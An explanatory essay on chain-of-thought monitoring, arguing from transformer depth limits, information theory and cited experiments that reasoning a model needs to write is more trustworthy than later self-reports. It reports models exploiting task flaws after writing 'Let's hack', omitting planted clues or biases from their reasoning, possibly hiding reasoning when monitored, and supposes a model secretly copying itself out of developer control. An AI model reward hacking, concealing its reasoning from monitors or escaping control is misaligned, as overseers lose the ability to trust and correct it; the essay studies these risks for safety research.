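# Why reasoning a model must write down is more trustworthy than its account of silent reasoning

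## Written reasoning, silent reasoning and later reports

A large language model is a program that answers questions, writes code and does other work by producing text one small piece at a time. Most of the strongest models now write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this working, or have other models read it, to see how a model got to its answer and to catch things like cheating or sabotage. They can also ask a model how it got to its answer after it has given one. The two explanations can match almost word for word, but they are produced differently, and this affects how much anyone should believe them.

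### How a model produces text

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In English most tokens are close to whole words, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, which has 12 words and becomes 27 tokens.

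The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position in the text, mixing in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A single run from the input text to the next token is called a forward pass. The vectors computed along the way are the model's hidden state. People can't read them like a sentence, but researchers have tools that recover some of what they encode.

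The model then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44. Once "all" is in the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" is the most likely next token at 0.77. A model writes everything this way, from a one-word reply to fifty pages of working.

The software stores the vectors from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, and later positions can draw on them, so the hidden state does not vanish when a token appears. But in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information travels only forwards along the text and upwards through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI laboratories, that information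 can get from a late layer back to an early one only by being output as a token and fed back into the first layer. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through text.

### One sum, three ways

Take the sum 7 + 8 × 2, and imagine a model so weak that it can manage only one operation per forward pass.

Asked for 7 + 8 × 2, a model writes "8 × 2 = 16", then "7 + 16 = 23", then "23". This is written reasoning, which is text that a model produces before its answer and reads back while working towards it. When the model comes to the addition, it gets the 16 from the text. If somebody stops the model after the first step and changes the 16 to an 18, the model should arrive at 25 if it is using its text. Researchers run tests like this, altering a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

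A stronger model gets the same question and writes "23" at once. Whatever reasoning it did was silent, meaning that it took place in the hidden state and left no text. The layers may have computed something equivalent to 16 along the way, used a method unlike any taught in school, or retrieved a sum that appeared often in the training data, and the answer doesn't show which.

When asked how it did the sum, the stronger model writes, "I multiplied 8 by 2 to get 16, then added 7." This is a later report, a description of how the model reached its answer. The model writes it after the answer is settled and does not use it to reach that answer. The report might be completely accurate, but 23 was already on the page, so changing the 16 in the report to an 18 would not change the answer. A model that had only memorised the sum could write the same sentence, because people normally explain such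 a sum that way. The network can still draw on the stored vectors from the silent calculation while it writes the report, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether it does.

The order of the text on the page does not reliably show which of these a reader is looking at. If the stronger model writes its steps first, they may be a formality, since it could have produced 23 without them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) adopts two terms for this from earlier work by Emmons and others. In chain of thought as computation, the model cannot solve the task in one forward pass and has to write out the steps. In chain of thought as rationalisation, the answer is already fixed and the text justifies it after the fact, so the true reason need not appear. Such a rationalisation is really a later report, even though it is placed before the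 answer. Needed reasoning is written reasoning without which the model could not have reached its answer, and steps that the weak model needs can be unnecessary for the strong one.

### Where silent reasoning happens

The simplest place for silent reasoning is inside an ordinary forward pass. Each layer works on what the layer below has computed, so a stack of layers can carry out a few steps in sequence before the model produces a token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers gave models two-hop questions, such as who the mother of a certain song's singer is, and recovered the middle term (the singer) from the hidden vectors.

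Designers can make room for more silent steps by running the same layers repeatedly, which is called recurrent depth or looping. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model that sends the text through one stack of 22 layers twice, so it does the computation of a 44-layer model while storing the weights for only 22 layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents an experimental model with eight layers: two to take the text in, four that form a loop, and two to turn the result into a token. With 32 turns of the loop, the text passes through the equivalent of 132 layers, and the user can ask for more turns on a harder problem.

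Raschka stresses that a looped model can still write out its steps. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, much as extra layers would, and a model that does more hidden computation may need to write less. Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) explains why safety researchers were alarmed when a news report linked looping to OpenAI's Astra model.

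A more radical design drops the token. Normally the model converts its final-layer vector into a list of probabilities, the software picks one token, and only that token goes back in as input. In Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Hao and colleagues built, the vector itself becomes the next input. The model does this several times before it returns to producing words. To train it, Hao and colleagues started from examples with written steps and gradually replaced the steps with these continuous thoughts. They trained the vectors only to help predict what came next, not to preserve the content of the sentences they replaced. A continuous thought that replaced "8 × 2 = 16" therefore may not encode anything a person would translate that way.

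Silent steps can also contribute little to the answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained small Coconut models and then removed the continuous thoughts at test time. Accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic problems, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task that involved tracing links through a graph, so the model hardly needed the continuous thoughts for that task. They also looked for the patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of an orderly search in the vectors, and found similar patterns in comparison models that did not feed vectors back in as input. They conclude that continuous thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". That seems right, and it means that reading vectors is no easy substitute for reading text.

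### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning text can be worth reading because it is faithful or because it is monitorable. Faithfulness is how far the text matches the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a written step faithful only if the hidden state encodes the step's content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the text to predict some chosen property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. It depends on who is reading and what they are looking for.

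Researchers cannot observe the whole computation, so they mostly test faithfulness through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a prediction game in which a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning on one question, then guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The more the reasoning improves the guesses, the higher the faithfulness score. The paper tests monitorability more directly, by altering the input in a way that changes the model's answer and checking whether a monitor that sees only the reasoning can detect the influence.

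Written reasoning that shows how a model reached its answer is usually also truthful about where the steps came from, but it can be false and still informative. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, gives an invented example in which a model has a mathematics problem it cannot solve and a planted clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model struggles with the problem, then writes that in a dream it saw it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, wonders a little later what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The model made up the dream, so its account of where the numbers came from is false, and under a strict standard the text is unfaithful. It passes a looser standard that METR also uses, because every step from clue to answer is on the page. Under either standard, an attentive reader would not believe that the model had solved the problem.

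METR then tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B with 131 clues of varying difficulty. A separate model, the detector, saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, and had to decide whether the model had used a clue or solved the problem honestly. It caught 99.3% of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of honest solutions. When the clues were easy enough to process in one forward pass, the models often didn't mention them in their reasoning, but the detector still caught about 99% of clue use. Presumably a derivation that stalls and then reaches the right number looks suspicious whatever explanation comes with it. These are models from 2025 and the clues are a stand-in for worse behaviour, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between how often the reasoning mentions the clue and how often the detector catches its use.

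A reader can also misjudge an analysis despite having everything needed to check it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a set of security analyses by another model, along with the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. For the main model they studied, the jury's verdicts matched those of human experts 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. The jury judged poorly, but that is not evidence against the faithfulness of the reasoning, since checking an analysis against a reference answer does not depend on how the analysis was produced.

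### What training rewards

Developers train a reasoning model in stages. In Jurafsky and Martin's outline, the model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then to follow instructions, then to give the kind of response people prefer. In the last stage, developers train it on multi-step problems with a clear right answer, as in mathematics or logic, and reward it for correct answers.

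In that last stage the reward usually depends on the answer and ignores how the working reads. Korbak and colleagues compare the working to the hidden state, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a right answer. This gives a reader some reason to trust the working, since a model gets no extra reward for working that looks innocent. The working may therefore show things that other training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. But the model also gets no extra reward for making its working legible or complete, and the plain English is largely a habit from the earlier stages. If a model came to use "16" to stand for something else, or skipped half its steps, the reward would be the same as long as the final answer was 23.

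Unlike the written working, a later report is part of the response, which the preference stage trains directly. People who rate an explanation of a sum can tell whether it is clear and whether the arithmetic is correct, but they cannot see the hidden state, so they cannot reward the explanation for matching it. The working and the response are not completely separate, however. The same weights produce both, so training on one can affect the other, and developers sometimes grade the working itself for length or style.

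So a model can earn the first kind of reward with written working that misdescribes what the network did, and the second with a report that does the same. Any reason to trust either text must therefore come from how the text and the answer depend on each other.

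## The argument from need, premise by premise

The case for trusting needed reasoning more than a later report has four premises:

1. Between one written token and the next, a model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation.
2. An answer that takes more steps than that therefore depends on the text the model wrote on the way to it.
3. The text carries its information in the ordinary meaning of its words.
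4. What the reader wants to know is part of what the text carries.

If all four premises hold, the written reasoning is evidence about the computation that produced the answer. A report written after the answer fails premise 2, because the answer doesn't depend on it. The report may still be accurate, but a reader needs another reason to believe it, such as evidence that models can detect their own hidden states.

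Korbak and colleagues combine the first three premises into what they call the externalized reasoning property. On a hard enough task, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. They leave out the fourth premise and warn that it can fail, because a chain of thought might contain only innocent-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere.

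Most objections to relying on chains of thought challenge only one premise. New designs that let a model compute for longer in hidden vectors threaten premise 1. The objection that a strong model could have answered without writing, so its steps are for show, disputes premise 2. Worries about private codes, and the finding that meaningless filler tokens sometimes improve answers too, cast doubt on premise 3, that the words help through their ordinary meaning. When a model's written reasoning omits the hint or prejudice that swayed its answer, premise 4 fails, even if the other three hold.

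Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, disagrees with the argument from need mostly about how many tasks require explicit intermediate steps. Wang compares three views of how a model reasons: through its hidden state, through the words it writes, or through extra computation in any form. Wang favours the hidden state as the default, partly because researchers can often tell from the hidden vectors whether an answer will be right before the model has finished writing its reasoning. But Wang makes an exception for tasks that do require explicit steps, which are the only tasks the argument from need covers.

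### Two causal chains

When a model must write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the question leads to the text and the text leads to the answer. When it reasons silently and reports afterward, the question leads to a hidden state that produces the answer, and the report plays no part in producing it. At best, the report draws on the same hidden state. At worst, the model composes the report from the question, the answer and the way people usually explain such things.

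Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, named these structures "causal chain" and "common cause" and tested which one GPT-4 followed in arithmetic. When they replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition and from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication. Planting a wrong answer in the question lowered accuracy on addition to 82.6% but did not lower it on multiplication. This fits the idea that GPT-4 went straight from question to answer when adding and through its written reasoning when multiplying. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models can presumably multiply larger numbers silently, so they probably depend on written reasoning for fewer multiplication problems.

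A drop in accuracy shows that a model used its text, but not necessarily that it needed it. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on DeepSeek-R1, which thinks at length and then writes a separate set of steps before its answer. When they randomised only the later steps, accuracy on addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. The model had presumably already found the right sum in its thinking, so it can hardly have needed those steps. It seems to have followed whichever text was closest to the answer.

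To measure how much a model needs written reasoning, researchers have to stop it from writing any, and often they haven't. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons between answers with and without a chain of thought. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning when researchers asked for the answer alone. Ariel and colleagues then forced direct answers from 36 models by starting each answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. For the most accurate model, a chain of thought improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over merely asking for a direct answer, and by 16.0 points over forcing one. Studies that only ask can therefore make written reasoning look much less necessary than it is.

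An answer that survives a change to one step may still depend on the written reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took problems that nine open models could all solve and tampered with the reasoning partway through. They inserted false mathematical facts, wrong steps, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia, then let the model continue. The models usually recovered, but recovering took more writing, and some kinds of tampering lengthened the reasoning by more than 200%. This suggests that the answer depended on the model having space to redo the work, rather than on any single sentence.

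Corrupting a step that the model needs should change the answer if the model can't write the step again, but corrupting a report written after the answer never changes it.

The same goes for falsehoods the model writes itself. If a weak model makes a mistake in a step it needs, it gets the answer wrong or uses more words to correct itself, so training that rewards correct answers discourages such mistakes. But a strong model that recalled the answer from its training data can report a calculation it never did and still be right.

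Even in text the model needs for its reasoning, this pressure applies only to falsehoods that later steps use. In METR's example, the model could make up a dream in which it saw the clue because the calculation didn't depend on the dream.

### Restarting a run from its text

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person in a room with a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset they can read the board and add one word. They lose whatever they worked out in their head unless they wrote it down or can work it out again in the next ten seconds.

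In symbols, if Sₖ is the prompt plus the first k tokens that the model has written, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where M is one forward pass that yields a token, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end. Nothing else goes into the next step. The stored vectors from earlier positions add nothing, because the model would compute the same ones again from the same text. Someone could stop a standard transformer halfway through a proof, delete everything but the prompt and the text so far, and hand those to a fresh copy on another machine. The copy would continue with the same probabilities for the next token, give or take rounding.

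The fresh copy also repeats the silent work the model did at earlier positions, so the hidden state can contain much that never appears in words. But none of that work can be deeper than one pass through the layers. Premise 1 depends only on this limit, and theorists have proved versions of it.

The premise that long reasoning must pass through the written text fails for a model that also carries hidden vectors forward from step to step. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that merges the top-layer vector from one step with the token just written and feeds the result into the bottom layer at the next step. A fresh copy that read this model's text in one ordinary pass would not have those vectors. It could rebuild them exactly only by replaying the whole run in order, repeating chains of hidden work that may never have been written down. Models with this feedback often write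 shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they can keep intermediate results in vectors.

The limit can also fail less visibly in looped models. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, concerns looped designs that share stored vectors between turns of the loop. Information from a late turn at one token can enter an early turn at the next without passing through text, so capping the turns per token may not cap the hidden computation over a whole answer. The post adds that it is unclear whether public assurances about the limited depth of OpenAI's Astra refer to a single token or an entire run.

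Memory raises the same issue over longer periods. An agent that summarises its earlier work in text, or exchanges text with other agents, can restart from that text, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts no extra hidden depth for it. If an agent instead stores vectors, reads them back and updates them, the hidden chain can continue from one task to the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) concludes that neither the size of the model nor the length of the text then limits the chain's length.

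For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, recommends in an issue brief on monitoring chains of thought that developers prefer designs that need written steps for long reasoning, all else equal, until tools for reading hidden states offer similar insight.

### Need and habit

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud, where a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, from the propensity to do so, where it could manage without writing but tends to write anyway.

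Propensity is useful while it lasts, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour that the final output might not reveal. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. But Korbak and colleagues suggest that a penalty on long reasoning might lead a model to skip important steps, or that a model might hide its reasoning if it learned it was being monitored. They also say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far came from necessity and how much from propensity.

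The argument from need applies only when a model must write down its reasoning to do a task. When it doesn't have to, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since the model could have done the harmful reasoning silently. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, would require a lot of planning, but they leave the question open. They also expect fewer tasks to need writing as models get better at silent reasoning.

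Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, count a chain of thought as necessary if the model would have less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. Such a chain can't be a rationalisation from start to finish, because the model had no answer to rationalise when it began. But if the model settles on its answer halfway through, the rest of the chain may only justify that answer.

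### How much information the text must carry

The argument can also be put in terms of information, but this version is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model is asked one of 1,024 equally likely questions, each with a different right answer, and always answers correctly. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, its answer carries 10 bits of information about which question it was asked. If the model were sometimes wrong, its answer would carry less.

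Now suppose that the model answers from its written text alone, without seeing the question again. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing a message cannot add information about where the message came from. Here that means

I(question; answer) ≤ I(question; text)

where I stands for the information that one thing carries about another. The text must therefore carry at least 10 bits about the question.

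A single token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 17 bits, so one oddly chosen word would be enough to meet the ten-bit requirement. The model could also meet it by copying out the question, with no reasoning at all. The inequality sets a minimum amount of information but doesn't restrict its form.

In an ordinary transformer, the question stays in the input and feeds into every new token, so information can reach the answer without passing through the written reasoning. That makes the written reasoning only a partial bottleneck. On an easy question, the answer could be right even if the written reasoning contributed nothing to it.

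*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) closed the direct route from question to answer by training a model to answer from its chain of thought without access to the question. Training raised the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 19.6% to 57.1%. Across tasks, the model came within about three or four percentage points of a comparable model that still had access to the question.

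For ordinary models, a better measure is how much someone who already has the question can learn about the answer from the text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a monitor gains nothing from reading the text unless this amount is above zero. They add that reasoning the model needs meets this condition, but so can a justification written after the fact.

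The monitor may also not learn what it is looking for even when the condition is met. Suppose that, given only the question, every whole number from 0 to 1,023 is equally likely to be the answer, and the text narrows it down to 46 or 47. The text has supplied nine of the ten bits, but a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is odd has learned nothing. Premise 4 fails here even though the text is informative by any general measure.

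The claim that needed reasoning always meets the condition has a further problem. If a model reaches the same right answer on every run, then strictly speaking the question alone determines the answer, and the text adds zero bits no matter how much the model needed it. Information theory doesn't measure how hard an answer is to work out, which is a good reason to state premises 1 and 2 in terms of computational steps, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, and to treat the information version as an illustration.

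### Constrained, true and complete

The first two premises imply only that the text a model needs, together with the question, must contain something from which the model can reach its answer. They don't imply that the text is true or complete.

Levy and colleagues show the gap with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The formula for each number uses all the earlier ones. A simple program could read the list so far, compute the next number and add it to the list. To get to 42, it would need 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 on the page, but those numbers don't show the formula. A program that computed two numbers at a time and wrote down only one of them would leave gaps in the list and still get to 42. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads. It would need the entries on its page, which would begin 11, 11,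 12, 15, 24, but every entry would be wrong if read as an ordinary Catalan number.

The depth limit doesn't rule out such a code, so premise 3 needs separate support, which comes from how models are trained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model learns to use words by predicting text that people wrote, so it should use them in its written reasoning roughly as people do. Training for correct answers, by contrast, favours any use of words that helps produce them. They think this training has so far shaped chains of thought less than the earlier training, but that this could change if developers scale it up a lot.

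No usable text could be a complete record of what influenced an answer. Bürger and colleagues point out that such a record would amount to copying out the entire forward pass, and they ask only that the text mention the key factors. Even then, a model may need to write to reach its answer but not need to write about the factor that interests the reader. They give the example of a model that must convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can diagnose a patient. It needs to write out the conversion, but it could then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass, and the text might never show that age made a difference. A reader could use such a text to check the laboratory values but not to check for age bias.

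In experiments, Bürger and colleagues found that models left influences on their diagnoses out of their written reasoning, even when they could not have reached those diagnoses without writing. They therefore ask whether the model needed the text to process the particular thing the reader wants to detect, not just whether it needed the text at all. They hypothesize that monitoring becomes reliable when processing that thing takes many forward passes in a row. A plan to sabotage a computer system over several days would probably meet this condition, while a prejudice about a patient's sex might not.

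## Why long calculations must pass through written text

The number of forward passes a calculation takes depends on how much a model can do in one. Under Premise 1, a model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation between one written token and the next. Theorists try to work out this limit by comparing transformers to circuits.

### What one forward pass can do

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which performs one simple operation on its inputs and passes on the result. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long the calculation takes when many gates can operate at once. For example, adding up eight numbers takes seven additions. One person would do them one after another, which gives a depth of 7. But four people could add a pair each, two people could add up those four results,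 and one person could add the last two, which gives a depth of 3.

A forward pass can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, but the layers run in order, and a standard model has the same number of layers however long the prompt is.

Theorists group problems by the circuits that can solve them as the input gets longer. The class TC⁰ covers problems that need only a fixed depth, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial. The gates can take any number of inputs, and they include a majority gate, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. They then prove how much written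 steps add:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states.
- If it can grow as any polynomial, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, and their proof shows how the writing helps. A model can simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep, by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. To produce each token, it looks up the gate's inputs, which are already in the text, and applies the gate. This computation stays shallow even for gates deep in the circuit, because the model reads the earlier outputs back in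 as input.

The proof also explains why a handful of written steps adds no computing power in theory. Suppose the input has about 1,000 symbols and the model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1. Only 1,024 different texts are possible, so a shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written.

These results depend on how precisely the model stores numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow slowly with the length of the text, so that the model can keep count of positions. To prove that writing adds power, they also simplify attention and slightly alter how the model normalises its vectors. Li, Liu and colleagues mostly keep the precision fixed, as it is on real hardware, and round after every addition. This puts a silent model in an even weaker class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Such a model cannot determine whether a long enough string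 of bits has an even number of ones. Li, Liu and colleagues leave open whether the TC⁰ limit holds for floating-point numbers whose precision grows with the text.

The results also depend on unproved conjectures. The class NC¹ allows only two-input gates but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ and P both contain problems outside TC⁰. If they are wrong, fixed-depth circuits can do far more than they expect, and most of this support for premise 1 disappears.

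### Tracking five shuffled objects

The standard test case is a shuffling game. Five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and the model has to say where they end up after a list of swaps. A model that writes down the row after each swap only ever has to do one swap at a time:

| Swap | Positions | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | BCDAE |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | BCDEA |
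| 5 | 1 and 3 | DCBEA |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | DABEC |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | EABDC |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | EACDB |

A 1986 theorem by Barrington implies that if fixed-depth threshold circuits could track five shuffled objects through lists of any length, they could solve every problem in NC¹. So unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, a transformer that answers at once must fail when the list gets long enough.

Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this game, using whole rearrangements instead of single swaps. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five possibilities. With one, even shallow models did well. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers also trained models to output the running arrangement at each position without reading it back. Those models failed too, which suggests that the written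 steps helped because the models read them back in.

### A parallel shortcut

The shuffling game looks as if it needs one step per swap, but it doesn't. Swaps 5 and 6 turn any row ABCDE into CEADB, and somebody can work that out without knowing what the first four swaps did. So four people can each combine two neighbouring swaps at the same time, and others can then combine the results:

| Round | Swaps combined | Effect on a fresh row ABCDE |
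|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | BCADE |
| 1 | 3–4 | ABDEC |
| 1 | 5–6 | CEADB |
| 1 | 7–8 | DBEAC |
| 2 | 1–4 | BCDEA |
| 2 | 5–8 | DEBCA |
| 3 | 1–8 | EACDB |

In the last round, DEBCA means taking the fourth object, then the fifth, second, third and first. Doing that to BCDEA gives EACDB, the same answer as before. Eight swaps take three rounds, 1,024 take ten and a million take twenty.

The rows after swaps 3, 5, 6 and 7 never appear in this calculation. If a model found the answer this way and later reported all eight rows in order, every row would be correct, but the report would not describe what the model did.

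Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that pairing works for any process with a fixed number of states. Some processes have even shorter shortcuts. A model can tell whether a light is on after a thousand flips of its switch by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd, which takes a single layer. Shuffles of four or fewer objects also have shortcuts of fixed depth, but shuffles of five don't, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. Liu and colleagues found that transformers learn shortcuts through ordinary training, but that these often fail on sequences of unfamiliar length. It is still unclear when training favours each kind of shortcut (*Sequential Group Composition*, 2026).

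For the pairing method, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) work out the number of layers in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. A list of n items needs at most

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 items and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which seems to leave out the rounding.)

Merrill and Sabharwal then trained models with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the five-object game and measured how long a list of rearrangements each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Following a list twice as long took about five more layers, close to the theoretical prediction. By their fitted line, a 24-layer model could follow about 300 rearrangements. Doubling the model's width, by contrast, added only about seven.

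So a model can do much longer calculations without writing than you would expect from counting the steps. But these models were trained on 100 million examples of a single game, and a general-purpose model of the same depth would probably manage far fewer rearrangements. We need experiments to find out how much general-purpose models can do without writing.

The same paper gives developers a reason to prefer depth to writing. For tasks like this one, the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, while the number of written steps has to grow faster. A looped model could therefore process a long list in fewer sequential steps than a model that writes out its reasoning.

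### Problems with no known shortcut

Pairing works for shuffles because the combined effect of a thousand swaps is as simple as that of one swap, since each is one of the 120 possible arrangements. Other calculations don't simplify like this. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by 1,003, and repeating. Starting from 5, this gives 25, 625, 458, 137, 715 and so on. Two squarings combine into a fourth power and four into a sixteenth. A thousand combine into a power whose exponent has 302 digits, and computing that power is the same problem as doing the thousand squarings.

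Cryptographers rely on repeated squaring having no fast parallel method when the divisor is the product of two large secret primes. Li, Liu and colleagues tested it with single primes as divisors, which don't quite meet that condition. The task was still hard for models to learn without a chain of thought, though a one-layer model can in principle do it by writing out the steps.

Other examples are evaluating a circuit gate by gate and checking whether a set of simple if-then rules, known as Horn clauses, contains a contradiction. Both are among the hardest problems in P. If either could be solved by a circuit of reasonable size whose depth grew only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, so could every problem in P, which theorists strongly doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add the problem of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random, which is closer to what worries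 safety researchers. They infer that a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. But these results concern the hardest cases of a problem, and many real plans may be easy.

One result needs no unproved conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study a chain of lookups in which each lookup combines the previous result with a new part of the question. They prove that a transformer with L layers cannot do L such lookups if

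H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from other positions), d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per value and n is the length of the prompt. A slightly deeper model with L + 1 layers can do it at a modest size, and so can a one-layer model that writes out L steps. The proof uses the fact that in these models earlier positions cannot see later ones.

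The bound is far too weak to apply to any real model. For a tiny model with one layer and one head of 64 values at 16 bits each, the left side is 1,024. The prompt would have to be about 10⁴⁸ tokens long before the theorem ruled anything out, and each extra layer increases that length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes more generally that the bound might be irrelevant to ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts have at most a few thousand tokens. The lookups are also more complicated than those in questions like who the mother of a song's singer is. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) explains that circuit theory doesn't show how fast the number of layers must grow with the number of links in those simpler chains.

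### Opaque serial depth

A developer choosing between two designs needs a number for each, and theorems about ever longer inputs don't provide one. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. They treat a whole run of a model as one circuit and mark the points where people can read what passes through, such as the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't include a readable point.

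Many different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of the model's parameters. Otherwise a deep calculation could count as shallow, because a huge table could list the answer to every possible input.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that performs the model's computation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Under the paper's counting rules, an operation on two numbers, such as adding or multiplying, has a depth of 1, and so does a function of one number. Adding up n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

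The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. As its last step, each hidden unit turns negative numbers into zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and removes negatives (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds up the results (2) and removes negatives (1), for a depth of 4.
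- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds up the results (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9.

The same method gives upper bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest (1B, with about a billion parameters) to 11,662 for the largest (27B). For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Increasing T from 1,024 to the maximum of 32,768 adds only 40, because 22 of the model's 26 layers use only the most recent 512 tokens.

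Figures such as the bound of 4,490 are more useful for comparing designs than for counting how many steps of reasoning a model can do in a row. Each layer contributes about 170 units of depth, mostly for multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's trained models, one round of pairing took about five layers, or more than 800 units at that rate.

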